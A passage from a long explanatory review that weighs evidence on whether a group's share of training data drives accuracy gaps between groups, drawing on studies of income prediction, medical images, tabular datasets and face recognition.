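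If 80 of the models answered "yes" instead, the average error rate would be 62%, mostly because of bias. More data might then increase the error rate, which would reach 70% if the extra examples only changed the other 20 models' answers to "yes". In yes-or-no tasks, variation between models can lower the average error rate when the typical answer is wrong.

The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in each component:

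gap = (noise_A − noise_B) + (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B).

A difference in variance often arises because one group has fewer examples or more varied features, and collecting more examples may reduce it. A difference in bias arises when the type of model suits one group better, as when a straight line fits A's data well but B's data follow a curve. A more flexible model is needed then, though making the model larger may not be enough. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), a mathematical analysis of regression models, describes differences in error between groups that a larger model does not remove.

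When groups differ in noise, narrowing the gap requires better information about the people concerned. Suppose a bank's records predict repayment well for people with long credit histories and badly for people without them. More rows with the same columns won't help, so the bank needs to measure something else about the second group. Chen and colleagues prove that when two groups differ in noise, no model can make their errors equal without extra information or some added bias or variance. Adding bias or variance usually means making worse predictions for the group that is easier to predict.

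The components can also cancel. Suppose A's outcomes are noisier by four points and B's smaller sample adds four points of variance. The classifier then has equal error rates on the two groups, and an auditor would see no problem. If the developer collects far more data on both groups, B's extra variance disappears and A's error rate is four points higher than B's.

Wang, Gao and He (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, make a related distinction between disparities inherent in the data and disparities due to choices in developing the model. They find that the best existing fairness methods remove most of the disparity due to development choices on standard tabular datasets. There is much more room for improvement in handling inherent disparities when the data has missing values.

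Random labelling mistakes behave like noise, and more careful labelling can lower the error floor. Systematic mistakes are harder to detect because the test labels usually contain them too, so a model that reproduces them scores well. Chen and colleagues do not analyse historical bias in labels, and Rolf and colleagues warn that choosing the best mix of groups for such labels would not serve the developer's real aim.

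### Income, deaths in hospital and book reviews

Chen and colleagues applied their analysis to three tasks. They trained models on random subsets of different sizes and fitted a curve to each group's error to predict how the gap between groups would change with more data. The curve has one term that shrinks as the training set grows and a floor made up of noise and any remaining bias. Rolf and colleagues later added a separate term for data from outside the group.

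The first task was to predict high incomes in the Adult dataset, using a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) without the person's sex as an input. The model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, and it wrongly predicted a high income for 3.3% of the other women and 11.1% of the other men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in missed high earners by 40%. According to the fitted curves, unlimited data would shrink that gap from 6 points to about 4 but leave the gap in false positives at about 8.

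More data would therefore help with one gap but not the other. Noise probably accounts for part of what remains. One method estimated the lowest achievable error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. The estimate is higher for men even though they are the larger group in this dataset.

Chen and colleagues then looked for groups in which the gap was especially large. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. They suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, splitting "managerial" into finer job categories could help more than adding more women to the data.

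For the second task, Chen and colleagues used doctors' and nurses' notes on 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston to predict who would die in hospital. Hispanic patients, with 3.4% of the data, had the lowest error, and the group labelled "Other", with 14.8%, had the highest. This contradicts the ranking version, under which White patients, with 70.8% of the data, should have had the lowest error. Death rates explain some of the pattern, since 18.4% of the "Other" group died but only 10.3% of the Hispanic patients, and deaths are harder to predict when they are more common. They don't explain all of it, because Black patients had a death rate close to the Hispanic rate, at 10.9%, but a very different error.

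Some of the gaps between ethnic groups narrowed as the training set grew. But among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and Chen and colleagues estimated that more of the same notes would not reduce them. They recommended adding laboratory results and fuller patient histories.

The third task supports the hypothesis most strongly. The model predicted a Goodreads review's star rating from its text, and only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. Adding reviews in the existing proportions lowered both errors but preserved the gap. Chen and colleagues then held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to an equal number. The error for women's books fell far below that for men's.

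This supports the intervention version and counts against the parity version, since equal numbers reversed the gap instead of closing it. The fitted floors were almost zero for both groups, which Chen and colleagues take to mean that noise plays little part in the gap. But floors of zero are implausible, because it would be hard to guess every reviewer's rating from the text alone. Chen and colleagues also warn that floors are hard to estimate from samples of ordinary size, and in a simulation where they knew the true values, curves fitted to small samples missed them.

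### Five datasets with different mixes

Rolf and colleagues tested the effect of share more directly on five datasets. For each dataset, they kept the training set the same size and varied one group's share from 0% to 100% in 25 steps, with ten runs at each step.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | Whether the thing pictured moves by air or on land | Animals, vehicles | 10,000 |
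| ISIC | Whether a skin lesion is malignant | Patients aged 55 and over, younger patients | 4,092 |
| Goodreads | The star rating in a book review | History books, fantasy books | 50,000 |
| Mooc | Whether a student earns a certificate in an online course | Students with at most secondary education, students with more | 3,897 |
| Adult | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | Women, men | 10,771 |

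CIFAR-4 is the cleanest test. Rolf and colleagues built it from photographs of birds, horses, planes and cars, so that animals and vehicles each have equal numbers of "air" and "land" examples. Changing the proportion of animals to vehicles therefore doesn't change the proportion of each label. In the ISIC data, by contrast, 31.4% of older patients' lesions are malignant, compared with 8.4% of younger patients', so changing the age mix also changes the proportion of malignant lesions in the training data.

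Error on a group generally fell as its share rose, as the intervention version predicts. Error over the whole population stayed nearly flat across the middle of the range and rose when one group almost disappeared. On CIFAR-4, it rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set, and on ISIC when older patients made up less than 20%. A developer can therefore often shift the balance between groups a good deal at little cost in overall accuracy. (Giving extra weight to the scarce group's examples during training helped most at the extremes, but less than having a good mix in the first place.)

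Performance on scarce groups tended to fall more steeply when the model's inputs included each person's group. Rolf and colleagues think the model then fits group-specific rules to very few examples. This is consistent with the pay example above, where a group's starting level can be learned only from its own members.

### How well the formula fits

To fit the scaling formula, Rolf and colleagues also varied the total number of examples, training 1,240 models for each dataset. They had to let the exponents differ between groups, although their result on the best mix assumes equal exponents. The fitted curves then followed the overall trends in all five datasets.

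The fits suggest that the value of a group's own data varies widely. On CIFAR-4, each doubling of the number of animal pictures cuts the term for the group's own examples by about 28%, and vehicle pictures add almost nothing to accuracy on animals. A doubling cuts the same term by about 13% for older patients in ISIC, and by only about 1% for women in Adult. On Goodreads, Mooc and Adult, the total number of examples has more influence than the number from the group.

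These figures are rough, because many combinations of constants fit the data almost equally well. The floors are especially unreliable. The estimated floor for women in the Adult data was zero, with a standard deviation of 0.052, but it rose to 0.055 when Rolf and colleagues gave the model the features that reveal a person's sex. The men's floor stayed at 0.16. A developer deciding whether women's error could fall further would reach a different conclusion from each estimate.

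Rolf and colleagues also used the formula to plan data collection. They drew a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each Goodreads genre, fitted the curves, and calculated the mix that should give the lowest error for the worse-served genre. They then drew new training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews. On average, the calculated mix gave a lower error for the worse-served genre than either equal shares or the genres' shares of the population, and it did not raise the overall error. The mixes that turned out best gave one genre only 1% to 7% of the reviews, far from an equal split.

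However, the recommendations varied widely from one pilot sample to another. For a new training set of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4%. For 40,000 reviews, it ranged from 0.002% to 82%. Such a forecast is of little use when the new dataset is much larger than the pilot. Pan and colleagues avoid pilot runs. They calculate which way to adjust the mix from how easily a model can separate the features, but their calculation assumes idealised data.

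Alloula and colleagues had more trouble fitting the formula to a model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. For men and women, the estimates of τ were around 3,000, with standard deviations of more than 13,000. The researchers suspect that the formula works only when a group's error clearly falls as its share rises, as it did in the datasets of Rolf and colleagues. In the X-ray data, the error for women and men hardly changed with their share, so there was no curve to fit. Alloula and colleagues therefore measure allocation sensitivity with straight lines and link it to latent separation, the distance between the groups in the model's internal representations.

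The formula also assumes that additional data never hurt, whoever they come from. Rolf and colleagues found an exception in the ISIC collection, which combines images from several studies. One of these, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. A model trained on all the images had an AUC of 0.890 on images from the other studies. Training without SONIC raised that AUC to 0.905.

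## What happens in medical and tabular data when a group's share is changed?

The scaling formula predicts that as X-rays of women replace X-rays of men in a training set of fixed size, a classifier's error on women will fall, quickly at first and then more slowly. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) ran this experiment in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* and found roughly that pattern. In other experiments on medical and tabular data, the effect of share ranges from strong to undetectable, and wrong labels often reduce accuracy more than a small share does.

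### Changing the sex ratio in chest X-rays

Larrazabal and colleagues used two public collections of chest X-rays. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, and Stanford Hospital's CheXpert has 224,316 images from 65,240 patients. In the main experiment, they trained a neural network on the NIH images to score each image for 14 diseases. The training sets were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% female, and they measured the network's AUC on women and men separately, using 20 random splits of the data. The male and female images included equal numbers of cases of each disease, so changing the sex ratio did not change how common a disease was.

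The network did worse on each sex when it had trained only on the other. The same drop occurred with two other network designs and with the CheXpert images. On average across the diseases, the network also did significantly worse on a sex when its share was 25% than when it was 50%. Raising the share from 50% to 100% made no significant difference.

This supports the intervention version, but only up to an equal split. Raising one sex's share of the training set from half to all doubles the number of images from that sex. If the doubling did not improve performance for that sex, then either the network had already learned most of what it could from those images, or images of the other sex were about as useful. Larrazabal and colleagues favour the second explanation and argue that diversity itself helps a model generalise.

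The same experiment counts against the parity version. Petersen and colleagues report that for pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) and pleural thickening, the network did worse on women than on men even when it was trained only on women. The gap for these diseases was wider with a balanced training set than with an all-female one. No disease clearly showed the opposite pattern.

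### Why a second X-ray experiment seems to disagree

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray*, varied the sex ratio in the same two collections. They concluded that the gaps between men and women came mainly from peculiarities of each dataset. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Larrazabal and colleagues | Weng and colleagues |
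|---|---|---|
| Women's share of training images | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 0%, 50%, 100% |
| Images per patient | No limit | One, showing the disease if possible |
| Frequency of disease | Same number of cases in each sex | Free to differ between the sexes |
| Source of labels | Software that reads radiologists' reports | The same |
| Model | One network for all diseases | A separate network for each disease |
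| Random splits | 20 | 10 |
| Measure | AUC | AUC |

The two studies seem to disagree mostly because they emphasise different comparisons. Larrazabal and colleagues mainly compare performance on each sex across different training mixes, which tests the intervention version. Weng and colleagues mainly compare performance on men and women under the same mix, which tests the ranking and parity versions, but they also found that a sex's share affects performance on it, strongly for some diseases.

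For most diseases, Weng and colleagues did not find that the network did better on men after training only on men and better on women after training only on women, as it would if share were the only cause of the gaps. For pneumothorax, their networks did better on men at every training mix in the NIH images and better on women at every mix in CheXpert. The ranking version can't explain either result, and a fixed difference in anatomy can't explain both, since it should favour the same sex in both collections.

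Weng and colleagues also tested the anatomical explanation by cutting off the lower two fifths of every image to remove the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap remained. This suggests that breast tissue isn't the main cause, but the crop also removed the bases of the lungs, so the test didn't isolate the effect of breast tissue. Ferrante, an author of the 2020 experiment, and Echeveste note in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) that breast shadows make a radiologist's examination of the bases of the lungs less effective in women. They still give breast shadows as an example of why a task can be harder for one group, but acknowledge that Weng and colleagues' results challenge this explanation.

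A single patient has up to 184 images in the NIH collection and up to 89 in CheXpert, so a few very sick people can dominate a training set. Weng and colleagues prevented this by using one image per patient. Choosing an image that showed the disease, where one existed, gave a considerably higher AUC than choosing at random. Weng and colleagues take this as a sign of wrong labels, because the labelling software may record "no finding" when a radiologist writes "no change from previous". Another possible explanation is that their rule takes healthy examples only from patients with no images showing the disease, and such patients may be easier to tell apart from sick ones.

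When disease rates are allowed to differ between the sexes, changing the sex ratio can also change the number of cases. If a disease is rarer in women, an all-female training set has fewer cases of it than an all-male set of the same size. Larrazabal and colleagues avoided this problem, but their training sets are less like the patients a hospital sees.

Weng and colleagues could not say what about the datasets caused the gaps, although large pneumothorax gaps appeared only on NIH test images. One possible cause is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat pneumothorax. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) shows that classifiers trained on these datasets are more likely to classify a patient as healthy if the X-ray shows no drain. They do worse on patients with pneumothorax but no drain, and on patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. If one hospital tends to X-ray women before treatment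 and men after, and another does the reverse, the gap could change direction without any difference in anatomy or share of the data.

### Anomaly detectors follow the rule most closely

The strongest correlations between a group's share and performance in medical images come from *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* (Meissen, Breuer and colleagues, 2024). Unlike an ordinary classifier, an anomaly detector trains only on images without signs of disease. It then scores each new image by how far it departs from what the detector has learned is normal. A group with a small share is at a disadvantage because the detector may treat the group's ordinary anatomy as abnormal.

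Meissen and colleagues trained 1,560 models on the NIH images, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. They compared women with men, patients aged up to 31 with patients aged 61 or over, and Black patients with white patients. In the test sets, half of each group had a disease.

The average correlation between a group's share and the detector's performance on it was 0.979 for sex, 0.971 for age and 0.682 for race, where 1 would mean that the results lie on a rising straight line. Meissen and colleagues drew a line between the results at 0% and 100% and used it to predict the results in between, with an average error of about 0.006. The correlation was much weaker, at 0.398, for white patients in MIMIC-CXR, the only collection with enough data to study race.

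These correlations show how regular the effect is, but its size was modest. Raising a group's share of the data from 0% to 100% increased the performance score by about 0.09 for women, 0.07 for young patients, 0.05 for men and 0.04 for older patients.

The parity version of the hypothesis failed for sex and age. With equal shares, the detector did better on men in all three collections, and in the NIH images it scored 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. Training on all women instead of half would add about 0.045 to the women's score there and take about 0.025 from the men's, leaving a gap of 0.04. The smallest gap came from training on no men in the NIH images, 70% women in CheXpert and 80% women in MIMIC-CXR. At equal shares, the detector did better on older patients than young ones in two of the collections and worse in MIMIC-CXR, while its scores for Black and white patients did not differ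 significantly.

The findings also depend on an unusual measure, the subgroup AUROC, which combines the detection rate for sick patients in all groups with the false alarm rate for healthy members of one group. Meissen and colleagues devised it because an ordinary AUC for women compares only sick women with healthy women. If having few women in the training data adds ten points to every woman's anomaly score, the sick women still rank above the healthy ones as often as before, so the AUC does not change. But a hospital that uses one threshold for everybody will send more healthy women for needless tests.

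When they computed an ordinary AUC for each group in the NIH images, the relationship disappeared. Adding images of a group did not improve that group's AUC, and adding images of men or older patients left every group's AUC similar or worse. The high correlations therefore mainly reflect how a group's share shifts its scores relative to a common threshold. Larrazabal and colleagues used the ordinary AUC, so they measured how well a classifier separates sick patients from healthy ones within one sex. If only the scores shift, a hospital could correct this by setting a different threshold for each group, but only if it knows each patient's group and has enough patients in every combination of groups.

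### When the direction of the gap depends on the measure

In *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, Straw and Wu (2022) trained four kinds of classifier to detect liver disease from blood tests. Their data came from 583 patients in India, 142 of them women. The table shows how many percentage points better each classifier did on men than on women, averaged over 100 runs, before and after Straw and Wu balanced the sexes. Negative numbers mean the classifier did better on women.

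| Classifier | Sick patients detected: before | After | AUC: before | After | Accuracy: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 21.0 | 12.9 | 6.8 | 0.6 | 3.0 | −6.2 |
| Logistic regression | 24.1 | 29.2 | 2.9 | 4.8 | −2.9 | −6.4 |
| Support vector machine | 2.6 | −4.6 | −2.4 | −9.1 | −3.0 | −11.5 |
| Naive Bayes | 19.3 | 19.8 | 5.5 | 5.5 | −2.7 | −7.4 |

After Straw and Wu balanced the data, all four classifiers were more accurate on women than on men, but three of them still missed a larger fraction of the sick women than of the sick men. Logistic regression had even become worse at detecting liver disease in women relative to men. Looking only at accuracy would hide these results and might suggest that Straw and Wu had overcorrected.

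This is a weak test of the hypothesis because 453 of the 595 women in the balanced data were artificial. Straw and Wu created them with SMOTE, a method that blends similar real records. This also lowered the disease rate among women from 65% in the real data to 31% in the balanced data. A classifier trained on mostly healthy women will tend to miss sick ones, but it will look accurate if most of the women in the test data are healthy too. The test data probably included artificial women, since Straw and Wu describe repeating their procedure, including the split into training and test sets, on the balanced dataset.

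Measurement causes a different problem in segmentation, where software traces the outline of an organ. Petersen and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues on heart scans, in which performance on a racial group consistently followed that group's share of the data, but performance on women and men did not. The usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by the software's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two volumes. If the software draws every outline 1 mm too small, a spherical organ with a radius of 30 mm scores 0.949, and one with a radius of 27 mm scores 0.943. Women's organs are smaller on average, so equally careful outlines can score lower for women. Sex and age are also only rough guides to an organ's shape, so a training set that matches the population on both may still have few organs of an unusual shape.

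### Scarce groups and absent groups

The Framingham Heart Study provides one of the clearest historical cases for the hypothesis in tabular data. It began in 1948 and recruited almost only white people until 1994. According to *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (Borza, Estornell and colleagues, 2024), the formula that doctors derived from the study predicted heart disease inaccurately for other groups. Researchers later re-estimated the weights of the same risk factors using data from racially diverse patients, and the predictions became about equally good across racial groups.

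In that case, the other groups were almost absent from the data. Experiments on tabular data suggest that leaving a group out entirely can do much more harm than including only a few of its members. Ceccon and colleagues removed 20%, 80% or 100% of a disadvantaged group from the training data but left the test data unchanged. In a separate experiment, they kept the whole group but changed some of its positive labels to negative. A positive label usually means the more desirable outcome, such as a high income, good credit or, for medical images, a diagnosis that leads to care.

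The table shows the gap in the true positive rate, the fraction of real positives that the model finds. The figures are percentage points in favour of the advantaged group, averaged over ten runs. The models were neural networks for the two medical image collections and logistic regression for the rest.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Original data | 80% of the group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of its positive labels flipped | 80% flipped |
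|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 52 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 62 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), African Americans | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 21 |
| Crime (local crime rates), communities not classed as white | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 62 |
| Folktables (employment), people who are not white | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| German (credit), people aged 25 or under | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
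| NIH chest X-rays, women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 40 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), people with dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 21 |

Removing 80% of the women from Adult cut their share from 32% to about 9% but widened the gap by only one point. Removing the rest widened it by another 12 points. The NIH X-rays were the only other case in which removing the disadvantaged group significantly widened the gap, the same direction Larrazabal and colleagues found. In the other datasets, the gap stayed about the same or shrank.

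The gap for unmarried people in Adult shrank from 36 points to 29 when the training data had no unmarried people. Only 7% of unmarried people in Adult have high incomes, compared with 45% of married people. A model trained only on married people probably predicts high incomes more readily for everyone, so it misses fewer unmarried high earners. It probably also makes more false positives, which the true positive rate doesn't measure.

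Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overemphasise underrepresentation in training data. Their results support this for the datasets they chose, but some of the tests could not have detected a moderate effect. In the German credit data, for example, the original gap of 7 points had a standard deviation of 13 points across runs. Removing people to change a group's share also makes the whole dataset smaller.

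Borza and colleagues found a similar pattern on the Adult dataset when they kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100% across 21 mixes. For race, age and sex, performance on each group hardly changed except near the two ends of the range, and significant gaps between groups remained. Alloula and colleagues also found that sex ratio had little effect in another set of chest X-rays. The lack of change in the middle of the range is evidence against the intervention version of the hypothesis there, while the jump near zero fits the idea that a model needs at least some examples of a group.

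A group's share had more effect when Borza and colleagues predicted whether intensive care patients would recover. Raising a group's share generally improved the AUC for that group, or at least did not lower it. But for ethnicity and sex, the same group had the higher AUC in every mix. Age was the only attribute for which some mix gave the groups equal AUCs.

These experiments assume that a developer can pick individual patients at random, but medical researchers usually recruit through hospitals. Borza and colleagues simulated a collector who chooses a hospital at each step to reach a target mix of patients. When this collector raised the share of an ethnic group or sex above its level in the test data, performance got worse for every group. Hospitals that supply many patients from one group probably differ from the rest in other ways, so relying on them makes the data less varied. Raising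 a group's share by recruiting from a few hospitals may therefore make the classifier work less well for that group.

On Adult, making the model more complex generally reduced the gaps that changing the mix of groups had not. Borza and colleagues used classifiers made of decision trees, and varied the depth of the trees from 1 to 8 levels and their number from 1 to 500. Overall accuracy also tended to rise with complexity, although the AUC fell slightly for the largest models. Chen and colleagues would call part of these gaps bias, because the simpler models could not fit the patterns in one group as well as those in the other.

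### Wrong labels and proxies

Ceccon and colleagues found that wrong labels widened gaps much more than removing people did. In the Adult dataset, changing the labels of a fifth of the high-earning women widened the gap as much as removing every woman. In the NIH X-rays, marking a fifth of the women's diseases as absent widened the gap more than removing all the women.

Wrong labels widen a gap most when the model can tell the groups apart. Ceccon and colleagues did not give the models a person's sex or race, but other columns can act as proxies for them. Adult, for instance, has a column that lists people as "husband" or "wife". To measure how strong these proxies were, the researchers trained a second classifier to guess each person's group from the remaining information. Its AUC was 0.93 for sex in Adult and 0.998 for sex in the NIH X-rays, but only 0.68 for race in Folktables.

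A model can learn from the wrong labels that women rarely earn much, but it needs strong proxies to apply this only to women. The proxies in Folktables are weak, so the wrong labels lowered the true positive rate for both groups, and the gap grew by only four points even when every positive label in the disadvantaged group was wrong. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the most revealing columns one at a time, wrong labels had less effect on the gap, which confirmed the role of proxies. A small gap can therefore mean that the errors have spread to both groups.

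Collecting more data with the same wrong labels does not fix the problem. When a fifth of the positive labels were flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data gave a smaller gap than including it in six of the eight comparisons. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so they are stronger evidence that the mislabelled data did not help than that it did harm.

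Petersen and colleagues give a real example of the same problem, a commercial algorithm that predicted patients' health needs. Obermeyer and colleagues found that its developers had trained it to predict past healthcare costs. These can understate the needs of racial groups with less access to care, whose members can be just as ill but cost less. Adding more patients from those groups would have given the algorithm more examples with the same error. Ceccon and colleagues could detect the damage in their experiments only because their test labels were correct.

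Random mistakes in labels can also create an apparent gap between groups when a model is equally good for both. Suppose a model diagnoses every patient correctly, but 10% of the test labels are wrong for older patients and 2% for younger ones. The model will seem 90% accurate for older patients and 98% for younger ones. This could happen with chest X-rays. Petersen and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues that found the highest rate of label errors among the oldest patients. When the training labels contain random mistakes, a model also needs more examples to reach the same performance.

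### Noisy measurements and selection

A model can also do worse on a group because the measurements contain less useful information about that group. Abdominal ultrasound images, for example, tend to be poorer for obese patients. Petersen and colleagues add that an important cause of a disease may be missing from the data. Hormone levels affect many diagnoses and fluctuate more in women, so a model without hormone measurements may diagnose women less accurately. Older patients more often have several diseases at once, which can make each one harder to recognise.

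Better data can narrow the performance gap between groups. Daneshjou and colleagues further trained existing skin disease models on images whose diagnoses doctors had confirmed by biopsy. According to Petersen and colleagues, this greatly reduced the differences in performance between skin colours.

The way patients enter a dataset can also mislead an auditor. If a model works badly for elderly people, and the women in the test data are older than the men, an audit by sex alone will find that it works worse for women than for men. Adding younger women to the training data would not address the cause.

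Differences in noise may also explain why Petersen and colleagues' Alzheimer's classifier improved for both sexes when women replaced men in the training data. They suggest that the signs of the disease may be the same in both sexes but clearer in women's examples. The model would then learn more about men from a woman's scan than from another man's. Changing the share of women had small effects in that experiment, perhaps because men's and women's brain scans look more alike than their chest X-rays, especially after software has aligned the brains to a common template.

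### Unequal difficulty and the best split

If a task is harder for one group, equal shares may no longer be the best mix. Borza and colleagues derive a simple version of this for a classifier that uses a single score. The expected gap in error between groups A and B is

√(2/π) × (s_A/√n_A − s_B/√n_B),

where s_A and s_B measure how noisy each group's labels are, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of examples. The gap is zero when n_A/n_B equals s_A²/s_B². If A's labels are twice as noisy as B's, A needs four times as many examples, or 80% of the data. The formula has no error floor, so it covers only the part of a gap that more data can remove.

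Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, used artificial data to test the effect of unequal difficulty. They created two equally difficult groups, "male" and "female", then made the female group harder by flipping up to half of its labels at random. With no flipped labels, equal shares gave the smallest gap between the groups and the highest overall accuracy. As they flipped more labels, the best mix moved towards a larger female share. With 25% of the labels flipped, an equal split still gave a smaller gap than a training set that was 80% female. With 40% flipped, the gap was 10.6 percentage points smaller with the 80% female set than with the equal split.

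More data helped the harder group because its difficulty came from errors in the training labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model's accuracy on the female group was still above 70%. If the test labels had the same errors, even a perfect model would score only about 60%, so the test labels must have been correct. With enough examples, a model can average out random mistakes in its training labels, but it could not do this if the difficulty came from inputs that lacked the necessary information.

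Claucich and colleagues then tried two real tasks. For detecting lung opacity in CheXpert, the best training set was 60% female, but the gap at equal shares was already small, so this is weak evidence for an unequal split. The result was clearer for recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The model did worse on men at equal shares, and a training set that was 80% male cut the gap by 3.4 points while slightly raising overall accuracy. Both results come from ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained networks. Ensembles also raised accuracy on both groups without changing the data.

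In these real tasks, Claucich and colleagues defined the harder group as the one with worse performance at equal shares. This definition doesn't explain why a group does worse. They acknowledge that one group's images may be more varied than the other's, in which case an equal number of images covers less of that variety. Such a group would look inherently harder even though the cause was too little data.

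## Does balancing a face dataset balance its accuracy?

Unlike the gender classifiers in the Gender Shades audit, face recognition software judges whether two photographs show the same person. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the software gives the pair a similarity score that depends on how close the two lists are. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software declares a match. In a false match, photographs of two different people score above the threshold. In a false non-match, two photographs of the same person score below it. Someone whose own phone rejects them can try again, but a false match can send the police to the wrong person.

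The training is also less direct, because developers usually train the network to tell apart the people in the training set, then use it on other people. Photographs of women in the training set improve accuracy for other women only if the network learns from them what distinguishes one woman from another. *Face Recognition Performance* (Klare, Burge and colleagues, 2012) explains that a group's small share of the training data could lower its accuracy because the features that best distinguish Black people from each other may differ from those that best distinguish white people. Software trained mostly on white faces may therefore discard information it needs to tell Black people apart.

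### Training on one group at a time

Klare and colleagues tested this idea on 102,942 police mugshots from Pinellas County, Florida, two for each person. They trained an algorithm called 4SF several times, either on a single group or on equal numbers from each group. They set its threshold so that it falsely matched 0.1% of pairs of different people, then measured how many same-person pairs it accepted.

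Training only on Black people raised the acceptance rate for Black people by nearly 2% over balanced training, and by about 5% over training on white or Hispanic people alone. Training only on white people raised the rate for white people by 1.5%. People aged 18 to 30 and 30 to 50 also did best when 4SF trained only on their own age group. These results support the intervention version of the hypothesis, but training on women alone worked no better for women than training on 4,000 women and 4,000 men, which does not support it.

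Training 4SF on balanced data did not make it equally accurate either, and it still did worse on women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. Three commercial products did worst on the same groups, and so did two simple, untrained algorithms that compare fixed measurements of the face's texture and structure. Klare and colleagues reason that untrained algorithms cannot have picked up an imbalance from training data, and conclude that women are inherently harder to recognise.

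This is a good argument against blaming the training data for the whole gap, but the two simple algorithms relied on a commercial program to find the eyes and line up the faces, and that program may have learned from unbalanced data. The word "inherently" is also too strong, because the test cannot separate the effect of women's faces from the effect of how women appear in photographs. Klare and colleagues suggest make-up as a cause, since two photographs of the same woman tended to differ more than two of the same man.

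### Algorithms that do better on local faces

The other early evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing algorithms by country of origin. Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, used 13 algorithms entered in a 2006 US government test. They combined the scores of the five East Asian algorithms and, separately, those of the eight Western algorithms. At the low false match rates that security systems need, the East Asian combination was more accurate on East Asian faces and the Western combination was more accurate on white faces.

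They then took 80 pairs of photographs, matched for sex and age, and measured performance across all thresholds. Both combinations now did better on white faces, but the difference was much larger for the Western combination. The local advantage therefore appeared in both tests, although the group with higher accuracy changed.

A much larger test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found a similar pattern. It covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and more than 18 million photographs, according to Courthouse News. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) report in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates often differed by factors below 3. Most algorithms produced more false matches for East Asian people than for Eastern Europeans, but some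 algorithms from China had low false match rates on East Asian faces.

This evidence is all correlational. Phillips and colleagues did not know directly what the 13 algorithms had trained on. They note that the developers had all taken part in an earlier contest whose dataset was 70% white and 22% East Asian, and suppose that the East Asian teams also used more local faces. NIST did not examine cause and effect. Developers may also use local faces to choose a design and check their progress, which could produce a local advantage even if every company trained on the same data.

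### Equal numbers of women and men

In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020), Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues examined ArcFace, an open-source face matcher whose training set was about 27% female. On three collections of posed photographs, a match threshold that produced one false match per 100,000 pairs of men produced about ten per 100,000 pairs of women.

Women's scores were worse for both different-person and same-person pairs. The software scored photographs of two different women as more similar than photographs of two different men, and photographs of the same woman as less similar than photographs of the same man. A measure called d-prime reflects both problems. It is the distance between the average scores of same-person and different-person pairs, divided by the scores' typical spread, so a higher value means a threshold can separate the two kinds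 of pair more cleanly.

Albiero and colleagues tested several popular explanations by keeping only some of the photographs. The table shows how far men's d-prime exceeded women's.

| Test photographs | All | Neutral expression only | Level head only | Forehead visible only | No make-up on women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots, African American | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.73 | 1.47 | Not tested |
| Mugshots, white | 1.38 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 1.34 | 0.87 |
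| University portraits, white | 1.04 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 1.46 | 0.81 |
| Web photographs, Asian | 1.03 | 0.94 | 1.11 | Not tested | 0.79 |

None of these restrictions removed the gap. Leaving out photographs of women wearing make-up narrowed it most. The remaining photographs of the same woman were more alike, but so were those of different women. At a fixed threshold, women would therefore have fewer false non-matches but more false matches.

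The team then trained two networks from scratch, each on a different collection with equal numbers of women and men and equal numbers of photographs of each. Women's same-person and different-person scores were still closer together than men's in all four sets of test photographs, although the difference between women and men shrank on the university portraits. This is evidence against the parity version, but it is weaker evidence of how much balancing helped, because the new networks were smaller than the original and trained on different amounts of data.

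### Closing the gap by making men harder to recognise

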